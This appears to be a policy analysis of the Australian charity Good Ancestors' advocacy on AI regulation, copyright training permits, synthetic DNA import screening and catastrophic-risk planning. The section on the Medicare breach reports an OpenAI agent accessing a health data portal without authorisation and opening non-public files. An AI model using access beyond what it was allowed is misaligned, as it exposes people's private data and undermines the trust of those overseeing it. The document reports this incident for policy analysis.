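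In April 2026 the charity supported a planned power for ministers to restrict high-risk technology suppliers, but pointed out that a minister cannot judge a model without information about it. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) called for mandatory disclosure by frontier developers and a national system for reporting AI incidents, like the one for aircraft. Reporting could be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Until disclosure became mandatory, the charity wanted operators of critical infrastructure to be wary even of suppliers that were as open as the industry norm at the time.

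### A permit to train AI

While asking for tighter safety rules, Good Ancestors moved closer to the AI companies' position on copyright. Training a large model involves copying enormous amounts of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. A text and data mining exception could make this lawful by letting developers copy protected works for training without permission or payment. The government had ruled out such an exception in October 2025.

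In March 2026, before a visit by Anthropic, the charity prepared a two-page brief for politicians and journalists. It told its government contact that a deal good for both investment and creators would require "movement on a copyright training exemption". It described this as "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us" because it usually called for more regulation of AI companies, but it thought the companies had the stronger arguments overall on this issue if someone dealt with the key risks.

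By May the idea had become a two-part scheme. An AI training permit would give a company legal certainty that copyright did not restrict its training in Australia. In return, the company would:

- pay a tiered fee into general government revenue;
- let Australian rights holders opt out by a practical method;
- meet the government's expectations of data centres, which include energy and water commitments;
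- accept other conditions in the national interest.

Separately, the government would set up a fund for creators, modelled on the Public Lending Right, a scheme under a 1985 law that compensates Australian authors and publishers for sales they lose when public libraries lend their books. The charity told officials that keeping the fee and the fund apart would help with constitutional problems and prevent people from describing the fund as a licensing scheme in disguise. It also joined the Attorney-General's reference group on copyright and AI, and submitted the paper there.

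Sadler made the public case in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, published in The Strategist in June 2026. He argued that licensing alone could not solve the problem, because training data come from all over the world and no existing licence or combination of licences covered everything a frontier model needs. A company could sign every agreement on offer and still face lawsuits from owners it could not identify or reach. A model trained only on easily licensed material would not be competitive. Companies could go to the United States, Japan or Canada instead, leaving Australian creators with little or nothing. A permit would not let companies bypass paywalls, so publishers could still sell access to paywalled material.

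The argument about unreachable owners persuasively shows that large-scale training needs legal cover beyond voluntary licences, but a statutory licence could also provide it. Australian schools already copy works under such a licence and pay a collecting society, which passes the money to rights holders. Under the permit, by contrast, no creator would have a claim on the fee. The charity said this flexibility would let government be more generous than any direct deal, but a later government could also use it to keep the fee and shrink the fund.

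When someone contacted the charity about the scheme in June, it replied that the permit was "the opposite of a text-and-data mining exemption", because an exemption lets companies use works for free and the permit makes them pay. "Opposite" is too strong, since both would let a company train on protected works without asking their owners. The permit's opt-out is not distinctive either, because the European Union's exception for commercial text and data mining also has one. The permit is itself an exception, and differs in its fee and other conditions.

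Sadler said the scheme aimed to deliver the consent, control and compensation that rights holders wanted. It does best on compensation, although he gave no amounts. It does worse on consent, because silence would count as agreement, and on control, because the government would set the price. An opt-out for Australians alone would probably also invite a challenge, because the Berne Convention obliges Australia to protect foreign authors as well as its own.

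The scheme is also strange for a charity concerned with catastrophic risk. Neither Sadler's article nor the emails list a safety test among the permit's conditions, though "national interest" could be read to include one. Sadler's reasons were mainly economic and strategic. He compared training models to owning a fuel refinery and running them to owning a petrol station, and argued that a country with the refinery would have bargaining power and reliable access to the best models. That might help Australia impose safety rules later, but it might also make ministers reluctant to upset the companies.

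In July the government took the opposite position on consent. In a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his own department. One principle was that no company may train AI on Australian creative works without the creator's consent, according to Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*. Creators were also to keep control over the price of their work. A minister might conceivably treat a failure to opt out as consent, but creators could hardly control the price if the government set the fee.

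The idea of paying creators remained, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that AI companies would have to compensate them. The Attorney-General was still consulting on the design, and researchers at ADM+S observed that nobody yet knew how, or how well, the government would protect creative work.

### The Medicare breach and the November rules

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. It opened both public and non-public files, and the government learned of this from OpenAI only in September, as Wang (2026) reported in *澳大利亚将对人工智能开发企业提出强制性安全要求*. OpenAI apologised. The incident closely resembled an example of unauthorised agent actions that Good Ancestors had given ten months earlier, in which an agent doing market research breaks into confidential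 databases. It did far less damage than the "moderate" harm in the stress test, but it gave the government a specific failure to fix, including the delay of about three months before it was told.

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The review made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned AI behaviour, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 and announced a new regulator that can enforce significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

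Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have six duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that these include assessing risks, maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment, allowing independent evaluation of models, rapidly reporting incidents, and disclosing safety and security frameworks.

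Several of these closely match the charity's requests. A separate set of consumer priorities, which MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026) dates to 20 July, is also close to the charity's 2024 argument about who should carry the burden.

| Good Ancestors' request | Government position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers responsible for risks that users cannot manage (2024) | A planned "digital duty of care" would make AI companies build in safety |
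| An Act that binds developers to safety standards (July 2025) | Planned, for frontier developers |
| Standards for businesses that deploy AI (July 2025) | The November duties apply to frontier developers |
| A regulator or minister with power to impose standards (August 2025) | A new regulator to enforce the duties |
| Published safety frameworks and model scorecards (August 2025) | Ongoing disclosure of safety and security frameworks |
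| Tougher safeguards for open-weight models (August 2025) | No specific rule reported |
| SOCI Act coverage of AI data centres (2024 and 2025) | No change reported; the July standards deal with energy and water |
| Incident reporting, perhaps voluntary at first (April 2026) | Mandatory from the start |
| Disclosure that lets outsiders test models (April 2026) | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
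| Training permit with an opt-out (May 2026) | Training only with the creator's consent |

None of this is law yet, and the duties are part of the planned Australian AI Standards legislation, as Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* explains. In July the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, but the November announcement set no date. Open-weight models may be the hardest case for the drafters, because the duties would apply to companies operating in Australia, but a developer with no business there can publish a model that any Australian can download.

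## Biosecurity and other catastrophic risks

Good Ancestors' main biosecurity proposal would change the rules for importing synthetic DNA and RNA. Laboratories order genetic sequences from companies that make them, and use them to develop vaccines, improve crops and study disease, but someone could also use them to construct a dangerous virus. Many large suppliers therefore screen orders by comparing each one with lists of worrying sequences and checking who the customer is if they find a match. Companies themselves took the first steps towards screening after scientists built a virus from chemicals in 2002, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

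### How the import rule would work

Australia cannot easily regulate a DNA maker in another country, but it can control what importers bring in through the Biosecurity Import Conditions system (BICON). Synthetic DNA that matches the genes of a microorganism generally needs a permit, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Importing nucleic acid*, and officials set conditions based on what the material codes for and how the laboratory will use it. These conditions do not require the supplier to screen, and Good Ancestors wants officials to add that requirement. The legal duty would fall on the importer, but suppliers that did not screen would lose Australian customers.

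The charity argues that the Director of Biosecurity could do this immediately, without a new law. That seems plausible, since in August 2022 the department changed the conditions of a standard permit to cover more synthetic material. But that change was about the goods themselves, and a condition about how a foreign company vets its customers would be a less familiar use of the power.

Screening would add a check even where a permit already exists, because a standard permit covers a class of goods rather than each order. The Department of Agriculture's *Permit to import conditionally non-prohibited goods* (2025), for example, lets Macquarie University import biological products in multiple consignments until 2030 and lists the exporter as "Various exporters". Under a permit like this, the department relies on the importer to follow the terms, whereas a supplier that screens checks the sequence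 being ordered. Because permits can last for years, a screening condition that applied only to new permits would take years to reach all importers. Some synthetic material, such as most DNA that matches animal genes, needs no permit, so the department would have to add screening separately to the rules for that material.

The rule would be least effective against someone willing to import illegally. Atanda (2026) points out in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that even in the United States, border agents have no standard protocols for identifying suspect biological material they seize.

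### From the Senate to the National AI Plan

Good Ancestors put the BICON proposal to the Senate's AI inquiry in 2024. In July 2025 it told Charlton's office that the new US AI Action Plan included enforced screening of DNA orders. That November it drafted a sentence for Australia's own plan that would have announced mandatory screening of all imported synthetic DNA and called Australia a world leader. The charity described this step as "very achievable and free".

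The government did not use the charity's draft sentence. The National AI Plan mentioned only that Home Affairs was coordinating what DISR called "a multiagency group on synthetic biology and AI". In February 2026 the charity told its government contact that it was excited "this made it into the plan". But the group already existed, and the charity had referred to it in the November email containing the draft, so at most the charity helped to get existing work mentioned.

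The Department of Home Affairs has released redacted minutes, apparently from this group, which suggest that officials were in no hurry. In minutes dated 30 January 2026, the agriculture department, which would have to impose the condition, raised education as an alternative to more burdensome rules. It gave the US and the European Union as examples, though the American plan and a 2025 European Commission proposal both addressed screening. The department also noted that traditional DNA companies had a good record of screening but that falling costs had brought in new companies, which it saw as a weakness in the voluntary system. At another meeting, attendees thought current regulations offered "a certain level of protection for now".

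### The letter to the agriculture minister

On 4 May 2026 the charity sent Julie Collins, the agriculture minister, an open letter with more than 125 signatures. The first was that of Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, also signed. People who work on AI safety outnumber biosecurity specialists on the list, and many signatories are members of the public. The letter, in the file released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes three recommendations:

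- Every BICON permit for synthetic DNA or RNA should require a supplier that screens orders and verifies the customer when it finds a sequence of concern, and there should be a way to check that suppliers comply.
- Applicants for higher-risk permits should get priority for the "fit and proper person test", an existing government background check, under published criteria.
- The department should review the whole system with other agencies, including the AI Safety Institute, and with outside experts. The review should cover DNA made in Australia and benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

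The signatories argued that AI had removed much of the protection that came from the rarity of expert knowledge. They cited the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology protocols, on which an AI model outperformed 94% of experts. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

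The letter quotes the result correctly, and o3 is now an old model. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which came out before the letter, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and newer models may well help more. As the charity told Charlton's office in November 2025, leading AI companies say their models might help a novice build a biological weapon if they had no safeguards.

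The signatories also cited a finding by the research group Epoch AI that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about eleven, had any safeguards. The figure covers all the tools surveyed, including any that could do little harm, so the minister could not tell from it how many dangerous tools lack safeguards.

Screening was a sensible precaution before chatbots existed, so the case for it does not depend heavily on these numbers. If AI does give more people the knowledge, controlling access to the physical material becomes more important. But AI may also make screening less reliable, because most systems look for resemblance to known threats. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that screening must improve as well as become compulsory.

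### Cost and coverage

According to the letter, screening would be cheap and would place "no additional burden" on Australian researchers, businesses or the regulator. Cheap is probably right. The supplier does the work by computer before dispatch, free tools exist, and the largest companies screen already. (The evidence cited is a cost-benefit analysis for Britain by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where the first signatory works.)

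The charity's claim of "no additional burden" can't be right, because someone in the department would have to check that foreign suppliers screen orders, run more background checks and carry out the review. Importers could pay for some of this work, because the Department of Agriculture may charge for assessment time on top of an A$79 application fee. Laboratories that now buy from cheaper suppliers that don't screen would have to switch, and legitimate orders that triggered a match could be delayed. These burdens are small compared with the harm of a pandemic, and the charity could have acknowledged them without weakening its case much.

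An import condition also cannot cover DNA made in Australia. The Gene Technology Act regulates work with genetically modified organisms, not specific materials or laboratories. In February the charity asked the government to regulate benchtop machines, but by May it wanted only a review of them. It probably wanted to limit its requests to what Collins could do quickly with her existing powers.

Other governments have tried to cover more, but so far mostly without binding rules. British guidance sets "baseline expectations" for suppliers, users and benchtop equipment (DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024)). New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would allow regulations that require local suppliers to screen and benchtop manufacturers to build screening into their machines (*New Zealand proposes regulatory requirements for nucleic acid synthesis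 screening* (2025)). When the Australian letter went out, the New Zealand bill had not become law and the European measure was still a proposal.

A US executive order of May 2025 directed the White House science office to update its framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis orders, according to EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025). A bipartisan bill of 2026 would require suppliers to screen orders. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). In August, Hopkins still listed gridlock in Congress among the obstacles (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026)). Hopkins also expects that suppliers elsewhere would adopt screening if the US made it a condition of selling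 there. Australia would then get much of the benefit without acting, although suppliers that don't sell to the US could still sell to Australians without screening.

There seems to be no public reply from Collins and no public record of a change to BICON that requires screening. Parliament amended the Biosecurity Act in 2026, but the stated purpose was to make biosecurity operations more efficient, according to OPAX's *Biosecurity Amendment (Improving Operational Efficiency) Bill 2026* (2026).

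### Comparing disasters

Good Ancestors Policy argues more broadly that Australia prepares for the disasters Australians remember instead of the ones likely to kill the most people. In a submission to Home Affairs from about 2023, the charity multiplied the yearly chance of each hazard by the number of Australians it might kill.

| Hazard | Basis of the estimate | Expected Australian deaths a year |
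|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | 206 deaths, 1970–2017 | 4.3 |
| Bushfires | 825 deaths, 1901–2011 | 7.5 |
| Floods | 1,859 deaths, 1900–2015 | 16 |
| Heatwaves | 354 deaths, 2000–2018 | 20 |
| Famine after a huge volcanic eruption | 26,000 deaths, once in 625 years | 42 |
| Pandemics | COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza | 190 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1–1% chance a year | 7,000–156,000 |

The charity called this the "crudest possible sketch", accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The volcano figure assumes that Australians would starve at the world's average rate, which is doubtful because Australia exports food. The pandemic figure is probably too low, because Australia's population during the 1918 influenza was about a fifth of today's and the sketch does not adjust for this. Even so, pandemics are about four times as deadly in the sketch as the first four hazards combined. That supports the charity's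 ranking, but not its statement elsewhere in the submission that research puts pandemics at least ten times above all other natural disasters combined.

The submission goes too far when it suggests that spending on a neglected catastrophe could be more than 1,000 times better value than spending on a common one. The charity based this on general ratios for the size of disasters and the spread between good and average projects, without costing any project. Its practical advice is better. A plan for a catastrophe, with regular exercises, might cost less than A$1 million a year, while a single flood levee can cost more than A$100 million. The charity also wanted a national risk assessment. About 90% of 35 countries surveyed in 2016 had one, but Australia did not. State and territory registers listed 31 risks in total, and only bushfire, earthquake, flood and storm appeared in every register.

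Good Ancestors said in its 2025 funding appeal that it had worked with an Australian university to compare catastrophic risks with traditional hazards. The appeal does not describe the method or results.

### Pandemics and indoor air

Victoria's draft biosecurity strategy acknowledged that at least 75% of new human infectious diseases since the 1970s came from animals, but the charity criticised it for offering no initiative to control such diseases. The charity also recommended cleaner indoor air, which would reduce deaths from infections, everyday pollution and bushfire smoke. One estimate attributes 417 deaths to smoke from the 2019–20 bushfires, which killed 34 people directly. The charity argued that no single agency has enough reason to pay for cleaner air because the benefits are spread across several. It thought building standards could keep the cost low but didn't estimate that cost.

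The charity says the public health leaders it organised also called for laboratory safety and research on indoor air, but it has not publicly named them or said what resulted.

### A fund and a tax deduction

Good Ancestors says it got a fund's rules changed, but does not name the fund. It is probably the Disaster Ready Fund, which pays for projects that reduce the damage from natural hazards. In its submission, the charity complained that no first-round grant had addressed a catastrophic hazard, and asked the federal government to reserve at least 20% of the money for national-level catastrophic risks. It also objected that applicants had to go through a state or territory, which had little reason to back a project that helped the whole country.

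That last obstacle remained in the 2025–26 round, when states and territories still received proposals first and passed applications on (NEMA's *Disaster Ready Fund Round Three 2025-26 Guidelines*). The charity had written that catastrophic natural hazards were already within the fund's scope, so the change may have been a clarification. For now, the only evidence that the charity caused the change is its own claim.

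The charity's claim that it won a government review's support for making more donations tax-deductible is easier to trace. The submission urged Home Affairs to raise the matter with the Productivity Commission's inquiry into philanthropy, whose final report, *Future Foundations for Giving* (2024), recommended making gifts to most kinds of charity deductible. A grant page on Manifund credits Nathan Ashby's earlier team with influencing charitable tax deductions, but this is a funder praising its own grantee. The Commission had already recommended widening deductibility in 2010, twelve years before Good Ancestors began work.
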